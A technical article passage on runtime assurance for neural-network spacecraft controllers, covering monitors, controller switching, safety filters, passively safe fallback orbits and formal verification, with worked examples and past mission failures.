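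Using the 6.24-metre threshold normally and the 11.53-metre one only after a thruster fails requires detecting the failure in time. The braking thrusters may not have fired since the approach began, so a failure could stay hidden until the fallback uses them, when the vehicle would already be 5 metres too close. A short test pulse from each braking thruster, before the vehicle reaches 11.5 metres, would make the smaller threshold much easier to justify.

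Even at a measured speed of zero, D is 0.73 metres, so the monitor would never let the vehicle cross the last 73 centimetres. If the boundary is the client's docking port, the team needs a different rule there, such as a maximum contact speed. It also needs an interlock, a check that blocks a manoeuvre when it would do damage, because a retreat after the latches have joined the two vehicles could tear the docking mechanism.

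A spacecraft braking along the direction of its orbit also drifts up or down, because its speed relative to the client changes the balance between gravity and orbital motion. In a typical low orbit, braking at half thrust from 0.23 metres per second takes 92 seconds, and the spacecraft drifts up or down by about 1.3 metres unless the fallback corrects for it. A monitor based only on distance to the boundary would not account for this drift.

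### Explicit and implicit monitors

The formula for D is an explicit monitor, which means it describes the edge of the recoverable set in advance. In their tutorial on runtime assurance, Hobbs and colleagues represent this edge with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set and zero on the edge. The onboard computer only has to evaluate h. The proof must show that the fallback, starting anywhere on the edge, never pushes the vehicle out of the set. For perfect straight-line braking, h is 2ad − v², where d is the distance to the boundary the vehicle must not cross. Full braking keeps h constant, so the proof takes two lines of algebra.

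Few cases are this easy. If the equations of motion are polynomials, engineers can search for a suitable h by optimisation, which takes a moderate to large amount of computation. They can also solve for the boundary numerically on a grid, but a grid with 100 points for each of the twelve state variables of a free-flying spacecraft would have 10²⁴ points. Methods that avoid the grid tend to find a set much smaller than the true one, so the monitor hands over in many states from which the fallback could still have recovered.

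An implicit monitor checks each command by simulation instead of using a formula for the boundary. At each control step, it predicts the state that the network's command would produce, then simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the command if the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a backup set, a small region where the team has already proved that the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. In the straight-line example, the backup set is every state where the vehicle is outside the boundary and no longer closing. Auto GCAS uses this method, comparing a projected pull-up with the terrain ahead.

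In a spacecraft example from Hobbs and colleagues, a simulated 50-kilogram vehicle had to stay outside a square region extending 500 metres from its target and under a speed limit that tightened as it got closer. The fallback solved an optimisation problem to plan each escape, which had to end on a path that would stay clear of the target without further thrust. The monitor only had to check one path at a time, which avoided the difficult task of deriving a formula for all the states with such an escape.

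This moves the computation from the ground to the spacecraft. Simulating the 92-second stop in steps of a tenth of a second takes 920 steps, and the monitor must finish them all within each control cycle. Checking for obstacles multiplies the work. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose filter checks a simulated stop against 120 laser range readings at 20 future moments, or 2,400 checks per step. A spacecraft computer is usually much slower than a ground robot's.

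Instead of proving a boundary, the team must prove that the simulation code is correct, that it always finishes on time, and that the real fallback will follow the simulated path closely enough. A speed error of 0.02 metres per second grows into 1.8 metres of position error over 92 seconds if nothing corrects it. The monitor also checks the path only at sampled points. This hardly matters for a simple stop, which comes closest to the client at the end, but a curved retreat could clip the corner of a solar panel between two samples. The team can sample more finely or enlarge the keep-out zone by the furthest the vehicle could stray between samples.

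Uncertainty about the vehicle's state also makes the worst case harder to find. In the straight-line example, the worst case is clearly the one where the vehicle is as fast and as close as it could be and its braking is weakest. With twelve uncertain state variables, there are 4,096 combinations of extreme values, and the worst case might not be among them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a form of reachability analysis that needs just one simulation with twice as many variables. It is fast enough to run in flight for some systems, but it overestimates where the vehicle could go, so the monitor switches controllers earlier.

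With the implicit approach, the program that plans the escape doesn't have to be trustworthy, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle can follow the last path that the monitor accepted. An implicit monitor is also easier to update. After a thruster failure, it needs only a new thrust figure, whereas an explicit monitor may need a new boundary and a new proof.

Most designs will combine the two. Proving a larger backup set on the ground allows a shorter simulation in flight. An explicit formula is probably enough for a straight final approach, and it is much easier for an assessor to check. An inspection flight around a client with large solar panels will probably need simulation.

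### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback keeps control permanently after the first handover. This latch is the easiest rule to verify, but one false alarm removes the learned controller for the rest of the mission. An unlatched monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the condition that triggered the handover no longer holds. Auto GCAS is in between, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the terrain.

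Designers can delay the return to the network in two simple ways. Hysteresis uses separate thresholds for the two switches, so a vehicle that switched to the fallback at 11.5 metres might not switch back until 17 metres. A dwell time keeps the fallback in control for a minimum period, perhaps a minute. The dwell time must apply only to the return, because a timer that also kept the network in control could block a necessary switch to the fallback.

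Phan and colleagues propose two more deliberate rules. One returns control to the network only if the state is at least a chosen distance inside the handover boundary, which is a form of hysteresis. The other simulates the network in control for a number of steps and returns control only if the simulation never triggers a handover. They used the distance rule for a wheeled rover and the simulation rule for an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas. The systems' behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact distance or number of steps.

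They also hold that the return rule cannot affect safety, provided that it never returns control in a state where the handover condition holds. This is correct in their model, because the monitor still checks every step and the fallback can always take over again. On a spacecraft, however, each handover also uses propellant and opens and closes the thruster valves. Braking from 0.2 metres per second, backing away at 0.1, stopping and accelerating again to 0.2 takes a velocity change of 0.6 metres per second, so five such cycles would take 3 metres per second. A return rule that allowed unlimited attempts could use up the propellant that the fallback needs.

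Repeated attempts are especially likely to fail with a frozen network, because it will probably cause another handover at the same point if the vehicle repeats the same approach. The *Neural Simplex Architecture* avoids this by retraining the network in operation. While the fallback controls the vehicle, the network keeps proposing commands, which are not executed, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the vehicle out of the recoverable set. A spacecraft team should be reluctant to copy this, because the tests on the original weights would no longer apply to the network in control. The team could instead retrain the network on the ground and upload the new version after testing it. Until then, it would be sensible to allow two or three attempts per approach, followed by a latch that only the operators can release.

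### Chattering and needless switching

Chattering is rapid switching between controllers at the edge of the recoverable set. It can happen even when every component is working correctly, and large safety margins make it worse.

Suppose the designers set the monitor for half braking thrust, but both braking thrusters work. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore delays and measurement errors. The monitor triggers 8 metres from the boundary, and the fallback brakes at full strength, which quickly brings the vehicle back inside the set. An unlatched monitor then returns control to the network, which may accelerate towards the client again. The vehicle ends up following the edge of the set, which requires an average deceleration of 0.0025 metres per second squared. With one-second steps, the fallback would be in control for about three steps out of four:

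$$\tfrac{3}{4}(-0.005)+\tfrac{1}{4}(+0.005)=-0.0025$$

Over the 80 seconds the vehicle takes to stop, control would switch between controllers about 40 times, and the thrusters would use twice the propellant of a simple braking manoeuvre. The vehicle would stay within its limits throughout, so it would pass a test that checked only for violations.

Noise in the estimates can also cause repeated switching. In the full worked example, if the true speed is 0.2 metres per second and the estimate varies between 0.18 and 0.22, the calculated trigger distance varies between 9.7 and 13.5 metres. A vehicle at 12 metres would then repeatedly gain and lose permission even though its danger had not changed. The gap between the two thresholds should therefore be wider than 3.8 metres, or 4.8 metres if the distance estimate can be off by half a metre in either direction.

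Needless switching, by contrast, can involve a single handover. A healthy vehicle with accurate sensors that triggers the monitor at 11.5 metres has 7.5 metres to spare, and could coast for another 38 seconds before it had to brake. The developers of Auto GCAS measured the same quantity, the time left before it is too late to recover. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds left would not count as a nuisance. An uncrewed spacecraft has no pilot aboard who might switch off the protection in irritation, so a docking team can accept a longer margin, but every early handover still uses propellant and may prevent the docking.

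Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how many time steps the protection spends in control, how much it changes the command, and whether it acts far from the limits. In flight, these measurements depend on what the spacecraft records. In the example above, the switching pattern repeats every four seconds. Telemetry that samples the active controller every ten seconds could record the fallback as active each time, making it appear to have been in control continuously. The spacecraft should count handovers on board and save the full data around each one.

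| Pattern in the telemetry | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Control changes hands every few steps and the thrusters fire in alternating directions | Immediate return at the edge of the set | Hysteresis and a dwell time |
| Handovers follow jumps in the speed estimate | Noise moves the trigger distance | Better filtering of the estimate, or a wider gap between thresholds |
| Handovers occur with plenty of time left and small estimation errors | Margins larger than the vehicle needs | Smaller margins, once flight data support them |
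| Each attempt ends at the same point | The frozen network repeats its command | A limit on attempts, then retraining on the ground |

Training can also reduce the number of handovers. Phan and colleagues used two methods to train networks to balance an inverted pendulum. In one, the fallback's command replaced any unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the unrecoverable command, and the attempt ended safely. In tests from 1,000 random starting states, the networks trained with replacements produced an unrecoverable command every time, while those trained with penalties never did.

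Cinun and Hu kept their filter on during training, but they gave the training algorithm information about how the filter changed each command. When they removed that information, the robot's success rate in a very unfamiliar simulated environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. These are small systems, but both results suggest that a network trained with protection on may depend on it unless the training accounts for the interventions. A docking team should ask how the network was trained before assuming that it will rarely trigger the monitor.

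### Safety filters

A safety filter avoids the abrupt handover by changing the network's command only as much as necessary. The usual method relies on a control barrier function, which is a function h(x) like the one in an explicit monitor. If the vehicle moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the filter requires

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0$$

The left-hand term is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets the vehicle use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all at the edge. At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

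$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\;\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above for every limit}$$

where u_des is the network's command. If that command already satisfies the conditions, the filter passes it unchanged.

For the straight-line approach, again without delays or errors, h is 2ad − v². Taking u as acceleration towards the client and α(h) as kh, the condition becomes

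$$u\le -a+\frac{k\,(2ad-v^2)}{2v}$$

If k is 0.1 per second and the spacecraft is moving at 0.2 metres per second, the filter allows full thrust towards the client until the spacecraft is 8 metres from the boundary. At 6 metres it allows coasting but no acceleration, at 5 metres it requires half braking, and at 4 metres full braking.

The distance d cannot serve as h on its own, because the thrusters change speed first and distance only later. The command therefore does not appear in the rate of change of d, and the filter cannot enforce the condition. Cinun and Hu raise a related objection, that ordinary barrier filters can respect every present limit while leaving too little room to stop. This is a fair criticism of filters whose h describes only the present limit, but it does not apply to h = 2ad − v², which is zero exactly where stopping becomes impossible. When designers cannot find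 such a formula, they can build the condition from a simulated fallback, as an implicit monitor does.

### Choosing between a filter and a switch

A filter usually intervenes earlier than a switch but less forcefully. In the example, it starts limiting the network at 8 metres, while a switch with the same perfect information would wait until 4 metres and then brake fully. Raising k to 1 would delay the filter's first intervention to 4.4 metres and make it more abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both types, each in an explicit and an implicit version, on the same straight-line problem. All four kept the vehicle safe and allowed it to use nearly the same region, though the filters were slightly more cautious. The simulation had no noise, delay or second limit, so it doesn't show which type would do better on a real approach.

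Filters also avoid the abrupt switching of chattering, but noise still affects them. At 6 metres, an error of 0.02 metres per second in the speed estimate moves the filter's limit from coasting to roughly half thrust in either direction. Many spacecraft thrusters can only be on or off, so the vehicle must also approximate a half-strength command with short pulses. Filters would therefore lose some of the smoothness that makes them attractive for cars and walking robots.

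When several limits apply at once, a filter has a clear advantage over a switch because it can search for one command that satisfies them all. A switch needs either a fallback that respects every limit or a rule for choosing among several fallbacks. Hook and Skoog's drone responds to the worst danger first. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft following such a rule may avoid the ground by leaving its permitted area. Similarly, a docking vehicle that avoids the client first and a solar panel second might still end up in a collision.

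However, the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues require that, for each limit separately, some available command satisfies it from every state in the set. This is too weak when there is more than one limit, because one may require thrust to the left while another requires thrust to the right. The team must prove that from every state in the set, some available command satisfies all the limits at once, which is much harder. McQuinn and colleagues recorded 84 simulated failures, which show that the optimisation problem can have no solution even with perfect measurements.

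A fault can also leave the filter with no valid command. If a failure halved the braking thrust but the filter's model stayed the same, the filter would still find a valid command until the vehicle was 5 metres from the boundary. At 0.2 metres per second, the weakened thrusters need 8 metres to stop, so by then the vehicle could no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a separate fallback for cases where the filter finds no solution. A filter may therefore reduce how often the vehicle needs its fallback, but the team still has to build and prove one.

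A switch is easier to verify than a filter because its software only compares some numbers and selects a command, and engineers can test or prove that logic thoroughly. A filter with one limit is nearly as simple, since the optimisation reduces to taking the smaller of two numbers. With several limits, a filter normally needs a numerical solver, and the team must show that the solver always finishes within the control step and returns an accurate answer. Cinun and Hu avoid the solver by merging all their conditions into one, using a smooth approximation that never exceeds the smallest margin. This gives a short formula, but the merged condition is stricter than the original ones, and the guarantee covers only the sampled moments of the simulated stop.

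For a first docking mission, a switch with a generous boundary is probably easier to get approved. A team that needs a filter could place it inside that boundary to make small corrections, with the switch taking over if the filter fails. The safety case could then depend on the switch alone, so the filter would need less assurance.

### What the CubeSat study proved

The most detailed published proof of switching logic for a spacecraft comes from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System* (Gross, 2016) describes the design of runtime assurance for the attitude control of a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The design was for a laboratory test model with four reaction wheels. *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (Gross, Clark and colleagues,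 2016) is a conference paper that covers the same work.

The unverified controller could be anything, including a neural network. The fallback was a conventional controller with limits on its commands. At each step, the switching logic first checked whether the unverified controller had ever broken a rule. If it had, the fallback kept control permanently. Otherwise the logic checked two properties for each wheel:

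$$|\dot{\psi}_{\text{com}}|\le 181.3\ \text{rad/s}^2,\qquad |\psi+\dot{\psi}_{\text{com}}\,\Delta t|\le 576\ \text{rad/s}$$

where ψ is the wheel's speed, ψ̇_com is the acceleration that the controller commands, and Δt is the time step. The second limit is about 5,500 revolutions per minute. With four wheels, this gave eight properties to prove.

Gross used three tools at successive design stages. SpeAR checks written requirements after engineers translate them into precise logic. AGREE checks a design's architecture by "assume-guarantee" reasoning, in which each component guarantees something about its output if its inputs meet stated assumptions. AGREE combines these guarantees into a proof about the whole design. Simulink Design Verifier examines a detailed model that can also run as a simulation.

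SpeAR proved all eight properties for the switching logic, the fallback and the complete protected controller in less than a second, and AGREE did so in about 16 seconds. As expected, neither could prove them for the unverified controller. Simulink Design Verifier took 23 seconds to prove them for the switching logic and also proved them for the fallback, but it could not determine whether they held for the complete protected controller.

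The proof covers any unverified controller, however it behaves, which no amount of testing could do. Simulating every combination of starting and final orientation to the nearest degree, at 11 seconds each, would have taken about 760 million years. Gross also simulated 257 manoeuvres, and in 63 of them the conventional fallback controller would have exceeded the acceleration limit without the limits on its commands. A team should therefore not assume that a controller is a safe fallback just because engineers understand it.

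Gross's proof assumes perfect sensors, no faults and no outside torques, and it gives the controller and the simulated satellite the same fixed time step. Gross notes that delays in a real satellite could break the speed property. At full acceleration, a tenth of a second of extra delay would add 18 radians per second to a wheel's speed, about 3% of the limit.

Simulink Design Verifier found that a wheel could break the speed limit if it was already spinning too fast when the controller started. Gross added the assumption that no wheel starts in this state, which allowed the proof to succeed, and left logic to handle the case for future work. The case is realistic for a satellite in orbit, because a computer may restart while the wheels are still turning. A flight team would need a start-up check to ensure that the wheels are not spinning too fast before the switching logic begins.

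Gross formally proved only two of the satellite's thirteen requirements, both of which protect the wheel motors. He relied on simulation and other analysis for the rest, such as pointing accuracy and settling time. An earlier paper on the project, *Evaluation of Formal Methods Tools Applied to a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (Gross, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015), also found that the tools could not properly handle the nonlinear behaviour of complex systems.

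The two properties were also unusually easy to prove. A wheel at its speed limit is safe if the fallback commands no further acceleration, so the recoverable set is the same as the set of permitted speeds. By contrast, a docking vehicle at its distance limit may already be moving too fast to stop. The study is therefore good evidence that tools can prove the selection logic correct, but it gives no evidence that they can prove a set is recoverable.

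A docking team could still use tools that handle only linear arithmetic if it replaced the curve of required stopping distance against speed with a table and interpolated linearly between the entries. The stopping distance rises with the square of the speed, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies above it, and the monitor would trigger slightly early. With entries every 0.05 metres per second, it would trigger at most 12.5 centimetres early at half braking thrust. The tools could then check the table logic, while a separate calculation confirmed the entries.

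*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), from NASA's Langley Research Center, presents a more general method for the continuous motion. It combines the two controllers, the switch and a monitor that checks at timed intervals into one mathematical program, so that engineers can prove a safety property for every possible run. Its example is a drone approaching a wall, which is close to the straight-line docking problem. A proof for a spacecraft would still need a correct model of the spacecraft's motion and a fallback that provably does what the model assumes.

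## Choosing and verifying the fallback

Unlike a car, a spacecraft that brakes to a halt usually does not stay where it is. If it stops relative to its client while 100 metres above it, the two are still in slightly different orbits, and one orbit later the spacecraft is 3.8 kilometres behind. It can hold its position without thrusting only if it is directly ahead of or behind the client, at the same height. During a landing, it cannot hold its position at all without burning propellant. The safe action therefore depends on the phase of the mission, and one mission may need several fallbacks.

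### Five fallbacks and where each fails

| Fallback | Where it suits | Where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe mode: panels to the Sun, non-essential equipment off | A satellite with nothing nearby | Close to a client, because nothing controls the distance and the turn could swing a panel into it; powered descent |
| Actuators off | Pointing experiments; a vehicle whose present path misses the client | On a closing path; powered descent |
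| Abort burn | An approach with room to retreat | When the vehicle's orientation is uncertain, or its exhaust would strike the client |
| Drifting orbit that stays clear of the client | Waiting for hours at a distance of 100 metres or so | In the last metres, because the vehicle must first get out to that orbit |
| Simpler controller that finishes the task | Powered descent; the moments before contact | When the fault is in a sensor or thruster that this controller also needs |

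Turning the actuators off is the easiest fallback to verify, and an idle state was enough for InnoCube's pointing test. This fallback is safe only if the spacecraft's current path is safe. A vehicle 5 metres from its client and closing at 5 centimetres per second would touch it in about 100 seconds. A lander hovering 100 metres above the Moon would hit the ground at 18 metres per second, 11 seconds after its engine stopped.

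An abort burn that starts as a retreat can still take the vehicle past its client, because orbital motion curves its path. Suppose a vehicle 50 metres behind its client backs away at 0.2 metres per second. The burn puts it in a lower, faster orbit, and 23 minutes later it passes 320 metres beneath the client and moves ahead. That is a comfortable distance, but a team that simulated only the first few minutes would not know about the pass.

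A lunar lander can abort to orbit only if it has enough propellant left for a velocity change of about 1.7 kilometres per second, and a single-stage lander has usually burned most of its propellant by the final minutes of descent. Apollo's lunar module carried a separate ascent stage to reach orbit. A lander without one needs a fallback that can land, so engineers must verify a controller for the network's whole task, even if it lands less accurately.

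According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a vehicle with a shrinking margin has to slow down or take another measurement while recovery is still feasible. In the last metres of docking, a late retreat can be more dangerous than continuing, so the right fallback changes at some point from retreating to finishing the docking gently. The team has to choose that point and show that at least one of the two fallbacks works on each side of it. The paper adds that capturing a satellite would require models of contact and momentum, which a proof about free flight does not contain.

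Safe mode has the longest flight record, including some failures. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) blames a flawed safe mode for the loss of a science satellite three days after launch. The mode pointed one of the satellite's axes at the Sun, but spin about that axis is unstable, and the single gyroscope in use could not sense it. A slight imbalance between thrusters probably started a spin. The control system then fired the thrusters so often that protective software disabled the main set and then the spare. This left the satellite spinning with its solar panels nearly edge-on to the Sun, and the battery drained while the only operations crew was off duty.

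NASA lost its Lunar Trailblazer Moon probe to the same kind of failure in 2025. The *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the loss to a solar-array error combined with many erroneous actions by the onboard fault management. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that software pointed the panels 180 degrees away from the Sun, and that the manufacturer had not properly tested the software before launch.

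These cases can't show how often safe modes fail, because a safe mode that works doesn't lead to an inquiry. On the asteroid probe NEAR, one fallback failed and another worked. According to NASA's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of 1998* (2004), engineers had set a limit on sideways acceleration below the main engine's normal start-up jolt, so the computer aborted a healthy burn. The abort script was also missing a command. The probe then lost contact for 27 hours, fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel, enough to change its velocity by 96 metres per second. It survived because its lowest safe mode, a simpler fallback beneath the faulty one, finally stabilised it.

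*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) proposes four layers of control. Plan A is the primary controller, and Plan B is runtime assurance that intervenes briefly. Plan C holds the vehicle in a drifting orbit around the client until a stated condition allows a return, and Plan D is a Sun-pointing safe mode. This order suits docking because the vehicle moves away from the client before it gives up control of its position.

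### A passively safe orbit, worked through

Plan C depends on passive safety, which means that the vehicle stays clear of the client even if its thrusters never fire again. Let x be the vehicle's height above the client, y its distance ahead along the orbit, and z its distance to one side. For small separations from a client in a circular orbit, and with no thrust, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations are

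$$\ddot x=3n^2x+2n\dot y,\qquad \ddot y=-2n\dot x,\qquad \ddot z=-n^2z$$

where n is the orbital rate, the angle the client travels each second. With n = 0.001027 radians per second, one orbit takes T = 2π/n, or about 6,118 seconds (102 minutes).

Integrating the middle equation gives ẏ = ẏ₀ − 2n(x − x₀), where the subscript marks starting values. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\ddot x+n^2x=2n\,(2nx_0+\dot y_0)$$

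so the height oscillates around a constant average of (2/n)(2nx₀ + ẏ₀). Putting that average back into the expression for ẏ gives the average along-track speed, −3(2nx₀ + ẏ₀). Over one orbit the vehicle therefore drifts by

$$\Delta y=-\frac{6\pi}{n}\,(2nx_0+\dot y_0)$$

The drift is zero only if ẏ₀ = −2nx₀. For a vehicle 100 metres above the client, this means moving backwards at 0.205 metres per second. If it has no other initial velocity, its path is x = 100 cos nt and y = −200 sin nt, a closed ellipse around the client that is 200 metres high and 400 metres long. A vehicle that stops at the same point instead has ẏ₀ = 0 and drifts by −12π × 100 metres, or about −3.8 kilometres, each orbit.

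An error of 1 centimetre per second in ẏ₀ produces a drift of 6π × 0.01 ÷ 0.001027, or about 184 metres per orbit. An error of 5 metres in the estimated height has almost the same effect. The ellipse extends only 200 metres ahead of and behind the client, so this drift carries one end of the ellipse across the client within two orbits.

*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) gives the full solution for position at any time, which can be used to calculate the closest approach. The table lists the closest approach for the flat ellipse above and for a tilted version of it.

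| Error in the backward speed | Flat ellipse: closest approach to the client's centre | Tilted ellipse: never closer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm/s too slow | 25 m, after 71 minutes | 61 m |
| 1 cm/s too fast | 11 m, after 125 minutes | 95 m |
| 1 mm/s too slow | 1 m, after 18 hours | 96 m |
| 1 mm/s too fast | 3 m, after 19 hours | 99 m |

In that 2024 study, the vehicles collide if their centres come within 15 metres of each other, so three of the four flat cases end in a collision. The fourth narrowly avoids one. If the vehicle were 1.15 centimetres per second too slow, it would pass through the client's centre after 72 minutes. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* treats closed ellipses as parking orbits on which the vehicle will never hit the client, but this holds only if the speed is exactly right. With realistic errors, the flat ellipse gives the operators an hour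 or two to measure and correct the drift, but a vehicle that is on this orbit because its thrusters have failed could not correct it.

The tilted ellipse is a much better fallback. The vehicle starts at the same point with an added sideways speed of 0.103 metres per second, which gives z = 100 sin nt. It is then about 100 metres to one side whenever it passes through the client's height, so an along-track drift moves the loop past the client instead of across it. The family of ellipses in the 2021 docking study includes tilted ones, and a team should require the tilt.

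The equations leave out air drag. If drag slowed one vehicle more than the other by a ten-millionth of a metre per second squared, their separation along the track would change by about 6 metres in one orbit and 560 metres in ten. This growth is another reason to prefer a fallback that tolerates drift, and to give it an expiry time.

A fallback that keeps the vehicle clear of the client can still let the battery run down. The simulated vehicle in the 2024 study draws 15 watts and starts with 5 to 7 kilojoules, so with its panels facing away from the Sun it would reach the 1-kilojoule limit in about four to seven minutes. The simulation assumes that the Earth never blocks the sunlight, but a vehicle in low orbit typically spends about half an hour of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. A real vehicle therefore needs a larger battery, and its fallback has to control the panels' direction while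 the vehicle drifts.

### What the proof has to cover

A team has to prove that the fallback keeps some set of states invariant, meaning that a vehicle that starts in the set with the fallback in control never leaves it. The team also has to prove that no state in the set breaks a safety limit. The closed ellipses form such a set, but it has no thickness, and Hobbs and colleagues point out in their 2021 tutorial that the smallest disturbance can push a vehicle out of it. They recommend proving that a controller pulls the vehicle back, or finding a thicker invariant region around the orbits.

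The set must also include every state in which the monitor could call the fallback, and every state the spacecraft could reach during the handover delay. *Multi-Agent Transportation of Free-Flyers in Microgravity Via Pushing Interaction Under Human-in-the-Loop Control* (2026) handles a similar delay for free-floating robots that push a target. When the robots change places, the target is uncontrolled for a fixed time, so the design uses two nested sets. The primary controller may take over only in the inner set, which is small enough that a target drifting from anywhere inside it is still in the outer set when the robots are back in position. The backup controller has a valid command everywhere in the outer set and keeps the target there. A docking team could use the same construction, with the handover delay in place of the robots' move.

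The 2021 docking study is weaker on this point. Its fallback steers the vehicle to the nearest ellipse, but two of its monitors simulate this manoeuvre for only 5 seconds. An ellipse that passes 9.85 kilometres ahead of the client, the range at which the simulations began, needs a vertical speed of about 5 metres per second, which the vehicle's thrusters would take a minute to produce. Passing the 5-second check therefore shows that the manoeuvre begins safely, but not that the vehicle reaches the ellipse. The 2024 study checks that the vehicle would miss the client for 500 seconds, a twelfth of an orbit, with its thrusters off. In the flat case that is 1 centimetre per second too fast, such a check would not detect the collision until about eight minutes before it happened.

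The proof should include propellant because a fallback that relies on thrust fails when the propellant runs out. Hovering 100 metres above the client takes a constant acceleration of 3n² × 100, or 0.0003 metres per second squared. This uses 1.9 metres per second of delta-v per orbit, so a vehicle with a reserve of 10 metres per second could hover for about nine hours. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel as a state variable that only decreases, with a limit at zero. Under that rule, the ellipse is an invariant fallback but hovering is not.

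Thrust limits are easy to get wrong. To show that their vehicle can always obey its speed limit, Dunlap and colleagues prove a lemma that requires the maximum thrust to exceed a quantity, which is 0.286 for the values in their 2021 study. They judge a thrust of 1 newton sufficient, but the quantity is an acceleration in metres per second squared, and 1 newton accelerates their 12-kilogram vehicle at only 0.083 metres per second squared. The condition therefore fails. The vehicle may still always be able to obey its speed limit, because the lemma assumes a speed of 41 metres per second, which a separate limit of 10 metres per second on each axis rules out. Showing this requires a new proof. Their simulations did not expose the mistake, but an independent reviewer checking units would have.

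Finally, the invariance proof needs a worst-case bound on disturbances. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* notes that the uncertainty reported by a navigation filter does not supply one. That uncertainty describes the typical spread of errors, so the team has to justify the worst-case bound separately.

### Methods, and what each leaves unproved

#### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, and under the fallback it always decreases. The vehicle then cannot climb out of any region V ≤ c where this is true. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with motion along a line, where position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The controller commands an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, and the function is

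$$V=1.2x_1^2+0.2x_1x_2+1.1x_2^2$$

Differentiating gives V̇ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the region V ≤ 1 is invariant. However, the controller sometimes commands an acceleration of 1.27 inside this region, above the example's limit of 1. If the thrusters deliver only 1, V still falls, but the derivative above no longer proves it, so the designer must separately check the states where the command exceeds the limit.

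Finding V is the hard part for realistic dynamics, though computers are getting better at it. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a learned model on the ground to propose a conventional control law and its certificate together, so no neural network runs on the spacecraft. In its orientation-control example, the search adjusts fifteen gains of the controller and the certificate. Fast approximate arithmetic screens the candidates, exact arithmetic rechecks the winners, and the proof assistant Lean checks a formal proof for the best designs. This removes algebra mistakes like the one in the docking lemma, provided that someone has stated the right theorem, but it does not check whether the equations match the satellite's thrusters.

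#### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is less demanding than a Lyapunov function because it requires only that the vehicle cannot leave the set, not that it settles anywhere. Designers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but must then verify that network. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested this approach on a satellite rendezvous with six state variables. An existing tool verified a certificate with two layers of 8 units in 50 seconds and one with four layers of 8 units in about four minutes. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 units, the tool ran for two hours without producing an answer.

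Henzinger and colleagues instead check the certificate in flight, only around the states the vehicle could soon reach. The check took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available per control step, and it found faults in the certificate that the tool could not handle. For another faulty certificate, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. When the monitor finds a fault, it triggers a fail-safe, which the method assumes already exists. The researchers acknowledge that the fail-safe may act too late if the vehicle is already near the edge of the safe region. The monitor can support a fallback, but the team still has to verify the fallback by other means.

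#### Reachability

*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) combines reachability analysis with an invariance proof. The proof, done on the ground, shows that if the spacecraft starts within a small set of orientations and rotation rates, a fallback with limited torque keeps it there under any disturbance within a stated range. In flight, an implicit monitor uses this set as its backup set. The monitor computes a region containing every state the fallback could produce under those disturbances, rather than simulating a single path.

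The method was tested on a spacecraft simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with a person at a joystick giving potentially unsafe commands. The check took about a millisecond, a hundredth of the time between control updates. This is the best model here for a real fallback, because the proof accounts for torque limits and disturbances from the start. However, the guarantee holds only within the assumed disturbance range, and it covers only pointing, which doesn't involve the risk of hitting a client spacecraft or running out of propellant.

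#### Simulation campaigns

Simulation can include everything the proofs leave out, such as sloshing fuel, flexible panels and thruster pulses. But it covers only a few of the conditions that someone thought to model. The Lewis team simulated the satellite's safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours, and the satellite remained stable throughout. NASA found that the simulation had no thruster imbalance or initial spin and used the parameters of the higher, calmer orbit the satellite had yet to reach. A later test with real hardware lasted 100 minutes and also omitted the imbalance. Engineers on a commercial spacecraft with a very similar design had analysed thruster imbalance, found the instability and added a second gyroscope.

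A sensible approach is to prove invariance with a simple model and stated error bounds, then use detailed simulation to look for conditions that exceed those bounds. If the disturbance in a run is twice the assumed maximum, the run should count as a failure of the proof's assumptions even if the vehicle stays safe.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan instead of a controller

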